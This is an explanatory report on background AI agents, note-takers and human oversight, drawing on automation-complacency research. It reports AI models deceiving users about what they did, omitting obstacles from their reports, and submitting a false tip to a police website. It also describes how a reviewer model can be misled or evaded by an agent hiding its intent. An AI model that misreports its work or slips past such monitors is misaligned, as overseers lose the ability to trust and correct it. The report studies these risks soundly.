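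Microsoft announced Windows Recall in May 2024 as a searchable memory for new Windows computers. It saves a picture of the screen every few seconds and extracts the text, so the user can search for something like a chart they saw last Tuesday. Recall keeps the originals instead of replacing them with summaries, so a user who finds the wrong chart can see that it's wrong. People worried about the store itself, which would hold their messages, bank pages and anything else they had looked at.

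Microsoft had planned to turn Recall on by default. Security researchers showed that malicious software could copy Recall's database, which in an early version was readable whenever the user was logged in. In June 2024 Microsoft made Recall opt-in, required users to confirm their identity with a face scan, fingerprint or PIN before opening the history, and postponed the release. The feature reached ordinary users in April 2025. An icon on the taskbar shows when it is saving screenshots.

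Making Recall opt-in gave the computer's owner a choice, but not the people they talk to, whose messages Recall saves if the owner turns it on. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal responded by blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default, because Recall offered apps no better way to opt out. The block also stops people from taking ordinary screenshots of their own chats unless they change the setting.

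### Recording people who were not asked

Some meeting note-takers join the call as an extra participant that everyone can see, with a name such as "Notetaker". Others record the sound on one person's computer, so nothing appears on anyone else's screen.

A visible AI notetaker can disturb a meeting. It appears in the list of attendees, prompts someone to ask whose it is, and may make people more careful about what they say. A hidden one avoids this disruption and is less obtrusive for the user, but it does so by recording people who haven't agreed. Those people would have behaved differently had they known, so the user's convenience comes partly from their not knowing.

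The trials suggest that asking patients for consent causes few problems. The UCLA trial required doctors to get verbal consent, and fewer than 10% of patients declined. At UW Health, the 22 refusals amounted to less than 0.1%. UW patients who gave interviews tended to describe their clinicians as more attentive, but only 20 of the 856 invited took part. Patients may also find it hard to refuse a doctor, as employees would with a manager, so a high consent rate doesn't prove that everyone was comfortable.

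US federal law allows someone to record a conversation if one participant consents, and that participant can be the person recording. California and several other states require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. On a call between states, following the stricter rule is safer. European data protection law requires anyone who records people at work to have a legal basis for it and to tell them.

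Two lawsuits in California test these rules on AI tools. In August 2025 Justin Brewer, who had no Otter.ai account, sued the note-taking company for allegedly recording a call without Brewer's consent and using such recordings to train its software. In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, alleging that it had used an AI scribe to record a visit without asking. According to the complaint, the patient's note falsely stated that the patient had been told about the recording and had consented. A clinic that wants reliable proof of consent would need to record the patient's answer separately instead of relying on the software that drafts the note.

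## Agents that work while nobody watches

A note-taking program can leave out a client's condition, but a background agent can also reply to the client. The client may read the reply before the user has seen either message, so the user can miss both what the agent read and what it did.

### One email, from arrival to report

Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for software developers, explains that "always-on" agents are asleep most of the time. An event wakes the agent, which does some work, saves a record and goes back to sleep. Anthropic calls each stretch of work a run. A sleeping agent uses no tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for, so keeping one on call overnight costs very little.

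Anthropic says these agents have become practical because newer models better understand what a user wants and when to check in, and because long tasks have become much cheaper. Switching from its Opus 5 model to Opus 5.5 cut the cost of each solved task by 78% on one benchmark of long coding tasks, and the saving on typical work was 40%. Anthropic sells these models, and a coding benchmark doesn't measure how well a model judges when to contact a busy person.

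The model works much as it does in a chat window. The software around it makes the agent "always on", and Anthropic divides that software into an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. Suppose that at nine on a Tuesday evening, the account manager's client writes, "We'll renew if the price stays the same. Please send the contract by Friday."

The email goes into the event inbox, which is separate from her email inbox. The event inbox is a list, usually in a database, of things the agent has to deal with. The mail service notifies a small program that adds an entry to the list, and another program picks up the entry and starts the agent. Anthropic warns that if the mail service started the agent directly, which would be simpler, two events arriving together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. The list also tracks the status of each event and can drop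 duplicates, so if the mail service reports the same email twice, the agent handles it once.

A crash can still cause the agent to answer a client twice. If the computer fails after the agent sends its reply but before the list records the event as finished, the agent may handle the event again after the restart. A careful designer would have the agent check the sent mail before replying.

The agent reads the Friday deadline and sets a timer for nine on Thursday morning to check whether the contract has gone out. It needs the timer because no event will alert it if nobody sends the contract. The software also has to save the timer in permanent storage. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, the documentation for a service that runs such programs, warns that timers held only in working memory are lost when the system shuts the program down, whereas saved schedules survive.

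When the agent resumes on Thursday, the model retains nothing from Tuesday, so it relies on the notes the software saved. Here, they include the client's email and the account manager's instruction that only she may agree to a price. In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, the software keeps a log of the session's messages and actions outside the model's context window (the text the model can process at once). The model can resume reading the log where it stopped, or start a few events earlier.

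Long logs don't fit in the context window, so agent software often condenses older messages, a step called compaction. Like any summary, the condensed version can leave out something important. If "only I may agree to a price" becomes "discussed pricing with user", the model no longer has the rule. Anthropic notes that software can recover the original messages only if it stored them.

Permissions limit what the agent can do. Suppose this agent may read her mail and calendar, write drafts and send replies about meeting times, but may not send anything that mentions a price. It drafts a reply confirming the old price but doesn't send it. If the limit is only an instruction in the agent's notes, it works as long as the model follows it. Software outside the model could block the message whatever the model does. A rule about prices is hard to enforce this way because the software has to recognise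 a price in a sentence, so the safest version would block all the agent's emails to clients.

Finally, the outbox controls which messages reach the account manager and when. It could send the draft to her phone at 9:02 pm, or hold it until she starts work and deliver it with the night's other results in one message. Waiting does no harm here, since the client asked for the contract by Friday. The outbox is a sensible place to apply Horvitz's comparison of benefit and disruption, because all the agent's messages can be weighed there together.

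Faults in different parts of the system can look identical to the account manager. If the event inbox loses the email, or the outbox treats the draft as routine and holds it back, she hears nothing, just as she would on an evening when nobody wrote. She might not find out until the client tells her on Friday.

### Notify, question and review

For the outbox to work well, the designer has to decide what is worth telling the user. *Introducing ambient agents* (Chase, 2025) describes three common kinds of contact, with examples from an email assistant. Chase's company, LangChain, makes tools for building agents.

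An agent can notify the user of something important without acting on it. Chase's example is a request for an electronic signature. The agent can't sign the document, but the user should know about the request.

The agent can ask a question when it lacks information. If an organiser invites Chase to a conference, the agent can't know whether Chase wants to go, and Chase would rather it asked, as a human assistant would, than guessed.

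The agent can also submit an action for review, as with the account manager's draft about the price. The user can approve the draft, edit it or tell the agent what to change. Chase suggests that designers build in a review for any action that is dangerous enough, such as emailing an important client.

Reviewing takes the most attention, but it can still save time. Suppose the agent drafts ten replies. The account manager needs 30 seconds to read each email and 20 seconds to read the draft, so she spends a little over eight minutes. If she read the emails and wrote the replies herself, at two minutes per reply, she would need 25 minutes. She could save another five minutes by reading only the drafts, but then she couldn't tell whether they answered what people had asked.

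Explicit approval prevents mistaken emails only if the user reads the drafts properly, though Chase argues that with it "you can be sure that no errant email will get sent". Approval can also come too late. LangChain's software saves the agent's state between steps, so the agent can pause until the user responds. If the user takes two days to approve a draft that accepts a meeting, the meeting may be over. The agent should check the facts again just before it sends anything.

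LangChain's agents first contacted people through Slack, the workplace chat program. This got people's attention, but the messages piled up and people lost track of them. The company then built an "Agent Inbox", a separate page that shows every open request and works like a cross between an email inbox and a customer support queue. At launch it sorted requests only by time, though Chase planned to add sorting by priority. An Agent Inbox is easier to search than a chat, but it also gives people one more inbox to check.

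The three kinds of contact don't cover an email agent's decisions that messages need no attention, which are much of its work. Chase jokes that anyone he has emailed in the past six months probably got a message drafted by an AI agent, and that if he ignored them, "it's definitely the AI agent's fault". A designer can require a review before the agent sends an email, but ignoring one isn't an action, so it doesn't trigger a review, even though missing a client's request could do more harm than a clumsy reply.

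### OpenAI's dots

OpenAI's dots, available to anyone with a paid ChatGPT plan, use many of these ideas. According to Reynar's *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (2026), each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud, so it can work while the user's laptop is closed, and it can connect to over 4,000 apps. Users can message their dot in ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams.

Between conversations, a dot reads the user's connected apps to look for ways to help, which OpenAI calls "proactive research". During this research it uses tools that can read information but not change it. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that a dot can also run scheduled checks.

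In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and checks the shop's price-match policy, but it starts a refund request only once the user approves. According to Reynar, an early tester's dot noticed that the tester had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after getting approval.

The read-only limit is good because an agent that can't write to anything can't send a wrong invoice while its owner is asleep. But it doesn't prevent omissions, since the agent can still mistake an important email for a routine one.

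OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users define what their dot can do by itself. They can set their preferences with "Custom Rules", and a separate check runs before a dot acts. Keverenge reports that dots also ask for approval before sensitive actions. A rule takes the user's attention once, when they write it, while approvals take it every time. But people write rules before they know which cases will come up. The account manager might let her dot accept meetings with colleagues, and then find that a colleague has invited her to present prices to the client.

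Early testers found dots useful but unreliable. The journalist Casey Newton, who tried one for the newsletter Platformer, called it highly capable. It turned down a radio interview that clashed with Newton's schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer about a holiday policy and helped fill in an insurance document by finding the lease and searching city websites, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

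*Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026), a hands-on test for the publication Every, shows how background reading can help. While Shipper was rescheduling a flight, ChatGPT's dot warned that the new time clashed with a meeting request in Slack that Shipper hadn't read yet. It also filtered Slack requests and emails so Shipper could sort them without opening the inbox. Shipper soon used the dot more than any other part of ChatGPT.

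But Shipper had "frequent issues with permissions and dropped messages", found the dot too buggy to recommend and advised most people to wait a week or two. Shipper and the dot both got confused about whether the dot should work on its own computer, in the browser inside ChatGPT or in a separate conversation. The test lasted only a few days around the launch, so OpenAI may well have fixed these faults since.

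Dropped messages are worse than permission problems, which the user at least notices. If the flight warning had been one of the dropped messages, Shipper might have learned of the clash only after changing the ticket.

Reynar has a different objection, which is fair even though Reynar writes for a company that sells a rival product. A person's first dot works on that person's behalf, but other people may need to act on the same information. If a supplier emails a new renewal date and the dot quietly updates only its owner's calendar, the colleague who pays the supplier still has the old date.

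### Why frequent approval prompts fail

Requiring a user's approval is a poor way to keep an agent under control when the agent asks often. The clearest evidence comes from coding agents. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By default, Codex works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit one part of the disk and run local commands. It has to ask the user before doing anything outside the sandbox. Many of these requests are for trivial actions, such as fetching a web page or running a short script.

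Users found ways to avoid the prompts. Some switched to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox's limits. Others wrote very broad rules. A sizable minority of OpenAI staff who used Codex had allowed every command that begins with "python", which permits almost anything because Python is a general programming language. Still others kept the prompts but approved commands without understanding them, because they lacked the expertise or were tired of reviewing.

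In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, Codex took 9,280 of 10,000 actions inside the sandbox, and each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user with a prompt. At ten seconds per prompt, the user would spend two hours reading them, plus the time it takes to get back to work after each one.

Nearly all of those requests were harmless, so a user who approved all 720 without reading them would have been right about 99% of the time. That would be automation complacency, though it is understandable with so many prompts to read. A better agent would make the problem worse, because the user would see even fewer reasons to say no.

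In OpenAI's Auto-review mode, a separate AI agent judges each request to leave the sandbox, based on what the user intended, the company's security policy and the likely effects of the action. Trębacz and colleagues kept the reviewer separate because the main agent's job is to finish the task, which creates pressure to work around refusals, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should go ahead.

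In the illustration, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The user therefore had to answer three questions instead of 720, and people are much more likely to read three. If the reviewer refuses repeatedly, the software stops the run, which makes it harder for Codex to keep rewording a request until the reviewer approves it.

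Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests at OpenAI that users had approved. This is evidence that the reviewer rarely blocks what people want, but weaker evidence that the approved actions were safe, since users often approve things without understanding them.

Real dangerous cases were rare, so the researchers invented most of the ones they used to test safety. The reviewer refused 90.3% of the actions in which an overeager agent would have moved data where it shouldn't go, weakened security or done something irreversible. It did better on other kinds of danger.

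Suppose ten of the 720 requests are harmful, and the reviewer catches nine. A person who reads one prompt in five carefully and approves the rest would catch about two. To match the reviewer, they would have to read nine prompts in ten carefully. Few people would keep that up for 720 prompts, so Auto-review is probably safer than manual approval for most users, if its results on invented cases carry over to real ones.

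The reviewer has weaknesses that a careful human doesn't. The researchers and their automated attackers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It never sees what the agent does inside the sandbox, and an agent hiding its intentions could write a request that looks innocent. When the reviewer makes a mistake, the user isn't asked. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee.

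The method probably suits code better than correspondence. A coding agent can do most of its work inside the sandbox, but an email agent's most important action, sending a reply, always affects someone outside it. A reviewing agent could stop a reply that attaches the salary list, but it couldn't know that the account manager promised the client a discount over lunch. She still needs to read replies that commit her to something, and she'll read them more carefully if the software doesn't also ask her about calendar lookups.

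Incoming messages can also contain hostile instructions for the agent, so its actions need some check even when the user has asked for nothing risky. The separate check in dots appears to follow the same idea as Auto-review, but the Auto-review figures cover only Codex, and OpenAI published them five months before it launched dots.

### Too long to watch, too short to leave

An agent that needs no input can still take up its user's attention, because the user has to wait for it. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, studied what people do while an agent works for a few minutes. They interviewed 12 daily users of AI agents at a large technology company, including engineers, designers and researchers, and asked each to describe their last two or three waits.

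The participants couldn't predict how long they would have to wait. One said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten of the 12 often stayed to watch for mistakes, and this sometimes helped, as when one noticed an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. More often they couldn't follow the agent's running account of its work and felt they were wasting time. A participant without a technical background said "I basically trust it".

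Participants who left the agent working did no better. Eleven of the 12 switched to other work, and seven mentioned looking at their phones or social media. These activities often absorbed them for longer than they intended. Pu and colleagues point out that leaving a working agent differs from an ordinary interruption because the agent may finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment. The person has to keep the new task and the agent in mind. One participant said they missed an agent finishing "all the time", even when they were watching for it.

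Most participants wanted something useful to do during a wait, but they didn't want a program to tell them what it should be. They preferred help that they could start themselves and easily ignore. One said that "not every window of time needs to be filled with a system".

The researchers built Sidecar, a second chat beside the agent's own. Sidecar can read the agent's work as it happens but can't change it. It lists decisions the agent has made on its own and suggests related ideas to explore. For example, a user who has asked for a web app that assigns dishes for a shared dinner can ask Sidecar about other ways to assign them while the main agent works, then send it the best idea.

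Sixteen people built a web app and made a video, with and without Sidecar. With Sidecar, they felt less scattered and spent less time away from the task. They felt more involved in the agent's work and noticed things they had forgotten to specify, which they would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product. They also reported a higher mental workload. They didn't mind thinking harder about the task itself, but they had to work to understand how Sidecar's suggestions related to what the agent was doing, especially when the suggestions were several steps ahead.

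The study had only sixteen participants, most of the benefits were feelings they reported, and the comparison was with no help at all. Still, it shows that people can monitor an agent without reading a stream of technical messages, because a short list of the agent's decisions gave them something they could judge.

Sidecar fills the wait with more AI, which is an odd solution for someone who wants an agent to stay out of the way. The interviews suggest a simpler one. Pu and colleagues contrast these short waits with AI research tools that take a predictably long time, invite the user to leave and send a notification at the end. An agent that takes four minutes could likewise give a realistic estimate and say that it will notify the user when it finishes or gets stuck. If the notification is reliable, the user can do something else in the meantime.

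### Failures that nobody sees

People who leave an agent to work alone usually judge the result by its final report, which can be wrong. In September 2026, the day before launching its work agent dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*. OpenAI built dots on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which it considers much better aligned with what its makers and users intend.

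The next models didn't entirely fix the problem. In November, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

Failing to report an obstacle may be harder to catch than lying about an action. If an agent falsely claims to have emailed a client, the user can check the sent mail. But suppose an account manager asks for a table of all contracts due for renewal by June, and the agent can't open the file for April. It delivers a table without the April contracts and doesn't mention the file. If she checks the rows, she'll find them all correct and may not notice that some are missing.

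Other failures go unnoticed for a long time. In October 2026, Anthropic described unintended actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites. In one case, in July, a model had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam, but Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident. These incidents happened in the company's own evaluations and internal use, not in anyone's personal assistant, so they don't show how often an email agent does something similar. But Anthropic employs people to study its models' behaviour, while most people with an email agent have nobody else to check on it.

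How quickly someone finds a mistake depends a good deal on who it affects. A client who receives the wrong price will probably write back the same day. The Philadelphia police had no reason to tell Anthropic about one spam message among many. A supplier whose final reminder was archived before the account manager saw it might assume that she had read it and decided not to pay. She might then hear nothing more until the supplier cut off the service.

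## Why people stop checking reliable tools

The account manager could have found the supplier's reminder by opening the list of messages her agent had archived. Suppose she opened it every morning for two weeks, found nothing wrong, and then opened it only on Mondays. By the third month she opened it only when somebody complained. She had other work to do and skipping the list never seemed to do any harm, so she checked it less often without ever deciding that the agent was perfect.

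This is probably automation complacency. Automation bias is the related habit of relying on a system's advice or its silence. If she opens the list and moves past the reminder because the agent has labelled it "routine", she has looked but has still let the agent decide.

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission is doing the wrong thing because the system recommended it, such as paying an invoice that the agent marked as correct when the amount doesn't match the contract. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no warning. Both are the person's errors, though an omission by the tool often causes an error of omission. For example, an account manager might miss a payment because the agent left the reminder out of its morning report.

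### A steady tool and two other tasks

Much of the research on complacency comes from aviation. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people perform worse. Forty people ran a flight simulation on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They had to manage the fuel by hand and keep steering a drifting marker back to its target, while a computer routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, so people also had to watch the systems themselves.

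The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some people, reliability stayed either low or high. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures than those with changing reliability.

The experiment compared tools that performed consistently with tools whose performance varied, though it is usually read as a warning about very good tools. Part of the danger seems to be that people stop having reasons to think about a consistent tool, even if it isn't especially good.

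When people had only the monitoring to do, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. So they were able to see the failures, but they missed them when the other two tasks competed for their attention. An office worker with an email agent nearly always has other work competing for her attention, because she gave the agent her email in order to do something else.

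In these early experiments the automated task was at the edge of the screen, so people may have missed failures because they were looking elsewhere. *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* (Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, 1997) tested this by moving the task to the centre. Twelve people who weren't pilots did the same three kinds of task over two days. For six of them, an automated routine caught a constant 87.5% of malfunctions. For the other six, it alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. The researchers disabled the routine for the last 20 minutes.

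People whose tool had constant reliability still monitored it poorly, even with its display right in front of them, while those whose tool varied in reliability did not have this problem. The researchers found no sign that anyone was trading one task off against another, and concluded that a central display can't prevent the problem. The experiment had only 12 participants, and the display was in the centre for all of them, so it can't show whether moving it there helped a little.

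Making the agent's work more visible may not be enough to restore checking. The account manager needs to be able to find the list of archived messages, and moving it from a hidden menu to a panel beside her document would save her some clicks. But if she has stopped expecting to find anything in it, she may see the panel all day without reading it.

### Where people look

The aviation psychologist Christopher Wickens developed a model that helps to explain this result. It estimates how likely people are to look at each part of their surroundings, such as an instrument or a window, which the model calls an area of interest (AOI). Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, who built the model into NASA's simulation software, give it as:

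P(AOI) = s × S − ef × EF + ex × EX + v × V

The capital letters stand for salience, effort, expectancy and value, and each small letter is the weight given to that property. Salience is how strongly a sudden event, such as a flashing warning, attracts the eyes. Effort is the only term that lowers the score, because people look less often at things that are further away. Expectancy is how often something changes in a given place, on the assumption that people look more often where they expect something new. Value is how much it matters to see what is there, or how serious it would be to miss it.

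In the NASA software, effort, expectancy and value range from 0 to 1, and the salience of an event ranges from 1, for a change that doesn't brighten the display, to 4, for flashing. The software calculates a place's value by multiplying the importance of each task by the place's relevance to that task, then adding the results. For example, if avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 and holding speed and heading has an importance of 0.2, and the front window's relevance is 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, the window's value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

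We can apply the formula to the account manager as she writes a proposal, using invented numbers and setting every weight to 1. The document changes with every word, so its expectancy is 1. Its value is 0.4 and looking at it takes no effort, so it scores 1.4. The agent's log has a higher value, 0.6, because a missed message could be expensive. But she has never found a mistake in it, so its expectancy is 0, and opening it takes an effort of 0.5, so it scores 0.1.

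Putting the log beside the document might cut the effort to 0.1 and raise the log's score to 0.5, still far below the document's. If she had recently found several mistakes in the log, its expectancy might be 0.67 and its score about 1.2, so she would look at it nearly as often as at the document. Making the log flash would add 4 points and put its score well above the document's, but it would also draw her attention every time the agent did something as minor as archiving a newsletter.

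Moving a display changes only the effort term, which would explain why it helped Singh and colleagues' participants so little. The calculation also shows why good tools are hard to supervise. With each month without a visible mistake, the user expects to find less in the log, however valuable the log is.

The model's predictions have matched data reasonably well. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, pooled 25 flight-simulator studies in which something unexpected happened, such as another aircraft appearing on the runway. The predictions correlated 0.73 with the rates at which pilots missed these events, so the model accounted for about half of the variation. Pilots missed 50% of events outside the window when the event was the first surprise of the experiment, and 23% when they had already been surprised. They missed 41% of events on the cockpit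 instruments whether or not there had been an earlier surprise.

The same studies show a drawback of putting information in people's line of sight. A head-up display projects flight data onto the view ahead, so pilots don't have to look down. Pilots using these displays missed 36% of unexpected events outside, compared with 27% for pilots without them. Similarly, a panel of agent activity might distract an office worker from an unusual figure in her own spreadsheet.

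The formula predicts where people will look but not whether they will understand what they see. It would predict many glances at an agent that writes a line for every step, because the text changes constantly. But the people in Pu and colleagues' interviews who watched such a stream often couldn't follow it.

### Why practice and warnings don't cure it

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argue that complacency and bias overlap and that both result from how people allocate attention. A person with several tasks shifts attention away from the raw information the system is handling. As long as nothing seems to go wrong, the person has no reason to shift it back, and the habit grows stronger. Noticing a failure weakens the habit.

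A review of earlier research found that both beginners and experts become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't overcome this. It also found that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. If this is right, telling people to check an AI's output, as Apple's red warning about news summaries does, will probably change little. Copying a colleague into the agent's reports may not help much either, if each person assumes the other is reading them.

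The amount of work a system takes over also matters. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. The more the automation did, the better people performed in normal conditions, and the less work they generally had. But when it failed, they performed worse and understood the situation less well. The harm seemed most likely once a system went beyond helping people interpret information and started choosing actions for them.

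In an office, a program that sorts email by topic is on the safer side of that line, and an agent that decides which messages need an answer and writes the replies is on the riskier side. This is some reason to worry more about background agents than about note-takers. But the experiments tested older systems that did one narrow job, and a note-taker that chooses no actions can still seriously mislead someone with a bad summary.

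### Rare errors are harder to spot

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if looking for them is their only job. In visual search experiments, people say whether each picture in a series contains a target. When Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reduced the share of pictures with a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have found the same pattern in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

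A baggage-screening game shows how large the effect might become. Players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted only 27% of these very rare items, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some of the gap may come from unfamiliarity, since players had seldom seen the rarest items and may not have known what they looked like. People who use a reliable AI tool also seldom see its errors and may not know what they look like.

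*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) summarises eye-tracking research that found two reasons people miss rare targets. Often their eyes never land on the target. When they do, people are more likely to mistake it for something harmless than if the target were common.

Dewis and colleagues tested whether mind wandering also contributes. Sixty people each searched 1,420 screens for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared on half of the screens for one group and on a tenth for the other. After a quarter of the screens, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the group with rare Ts.

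This finding depends on people reporting their own thoughts honestly, and a target on one screen in ten is much more common than a serious mistake by a good email agent. Still, it fits what can happen when someone scrolls through a list of correctly archived newsletters. After the fortieth, they may still be looking at the list but thinking about something else.

The low-prevalence effect is hard to eliminate. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report some success with planted targets but list several other remedies that failed. Showing people which parts of the picture they hadn't yet looked at didn't help. Making people wait before answering didn't eliminate the effect, which is discouraging for the enforced review period in the Swedish medical scribe.

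Finding a mistake in a summary is probably harder than finding a T, because the searcher in the laboratory knows what the target looks like, while the account manager doesn't know whether to look for a wrong date, a missing condition or a message that shouldn't be in the archive.

### Fewer errors, but a larger share missed

A more reliable tool can therefore be safer even if people miss a larger share of its errors. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day. At 90% reliability it makes 50 errors, and a user who is used to finding them catches 80%. At 99% reliability it makes 5, and the user, who now expects fewer errors and checks less, catches 30%. The last row shows the result if the user gives the better agent three times as much work. The catch rates are invented.

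| Agent | Errors a day | Caught | Missed | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 actions, 90% reliable | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| 500 actions, 99% reliable | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 70% |
| 1,500 actions, 99% reliable | 15 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 70% |

With 500 actions a day, users miss 20% of the worse agent's errors and 70% of the better agent's, but the number missed falls from 10 to 3.5. Even a user who never checked the better agent would miss only five errors a day, half as many as the careful user of the worse one. Reporting only the share missed would make the improvement look like a decline.

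Errors differ in how much harm they do, so the number of missed errors isn't enough to compare the two agents. The better agent is worse overall only if its average missed error does more than 10 / 3.5, or about 2.9, times as much harm as the old agent's. This could happen because the easiest errors to eliminate may be obvious ones, such as a garbled name, which do little damage because the recipient notices them too. The remaining errors may be plausible ones, like the made-up aspirin allergy in a medical note.

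Users also change what they delegate. Someone who let the old agent handle only meeting times may let the new one answer clients, where the same kind of mistake does more harm. The better agent also takes three times as many actions, so the user misses 10.5 errors a day, slightly more than with the old agent. The user may still be better off, since the agent also does three times as much useful work.

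### Whether it makes sense to check less

The example also suggests that checking less can be a sensible response to a better tool. If it takes ten seconds to check an action, checking all 500 takes about 83 minutes. In that time, a perfect checker would find 50 errors from the worse agent, or one every 100 seconds, but only five from the better agent, or one every 17 minutes. Checking everything the better agent does is then worthwhile only if the average error would take more than 17 minutes to fix later.

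In *Attention and Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued that a missed failure in a laboratory study doesn't prove complacency. Someone watching several things should look rarely at one that rarely goes wrong. Even a person who does this perfectly will sometimes miss a failure because they are rightly looking at something else. To prove complacency, researchers have to work out how often an ideal observer would look and show that the person looked less often.

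*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated an ideal monitoring strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task. That strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied their model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than others, which counts against the idea that they were simply being sensible. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and the researchers concluded that this doesn't fit complacency, which should make monitoring worse as people settle in. Perhaps they fell short of the ideal because they hadn't yet learned how to divide their attention.

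The rational defence is weak for office work because it assumes that the user knows the error rate. She learns about errors mainly by finding them. With the better agent in the example, she finds an average of 1.5 errors in 500 actions, so she would estimate its reliability at 99.7% instead of 99%. If she then checks even less, she'll find fewer errors and raise her estimate again. Each decision could be logical given her estimate, even though the estimate is wrong.

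Not checking saves her time, but the harm from a missed error may fall on someone else, such as the supplier who has to wait for the money. Checking that seems excessive to her may be about right once other people's losses are counted.

Moray and Inagaki are right that people shouldn't respond to this by checking everything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers across two exercises, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that directed their effort, such as learning the AI's weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades.

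The laboratory term "complacency" covers some reasonable behaviour. This report uses the word to mean checking less than the error rate and the stakes warrant, so people who check a reliable tool less often aren't necessarily complacent. But most people who use an AI assistant know the stakes only roughly and the error rate hardly at all, so they can't easily judge how much to check.

### Silent defects in AI-written code

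In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) report a controlled study of how people check an AI coding agent. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they deliberately skipped checks on unimportant work, and some didn't notice they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist.

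In the experiment, 36 people who could program in Python each completed six short tasks in two rounds of three. In each task, the agent wrote a function directly into the file. In each round, one function was correct, and another had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. The third had a *silent defect*, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the checks. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent for as long as they liked.

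They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for the failures as for the successes, so it would have been useless as a warning.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the automatic checks, so laziness doesn't explain the misses. But their checks often couldn't have revealed the problem. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example from the instructions, or asking the agent to "check" its work, wouldn't necessarily expose this. Testing one charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

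Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the checking broke down. In 40 cases, people tested something relevant to the task's requirements, and in 35 of those the test produced evidence of the defect. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 cases and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test. In five cases, people had the evidence on their screens but didn't recognise it, which resembles the eye-tracking finding that people look straight at rare targets and dismiss them.

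People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so the figures don't prove that patience helped people find it. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing, presumably reading and thinking, so an employer who measured vigilance by counting keystrokes would probably reward the wrong people. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish good checking from bad.

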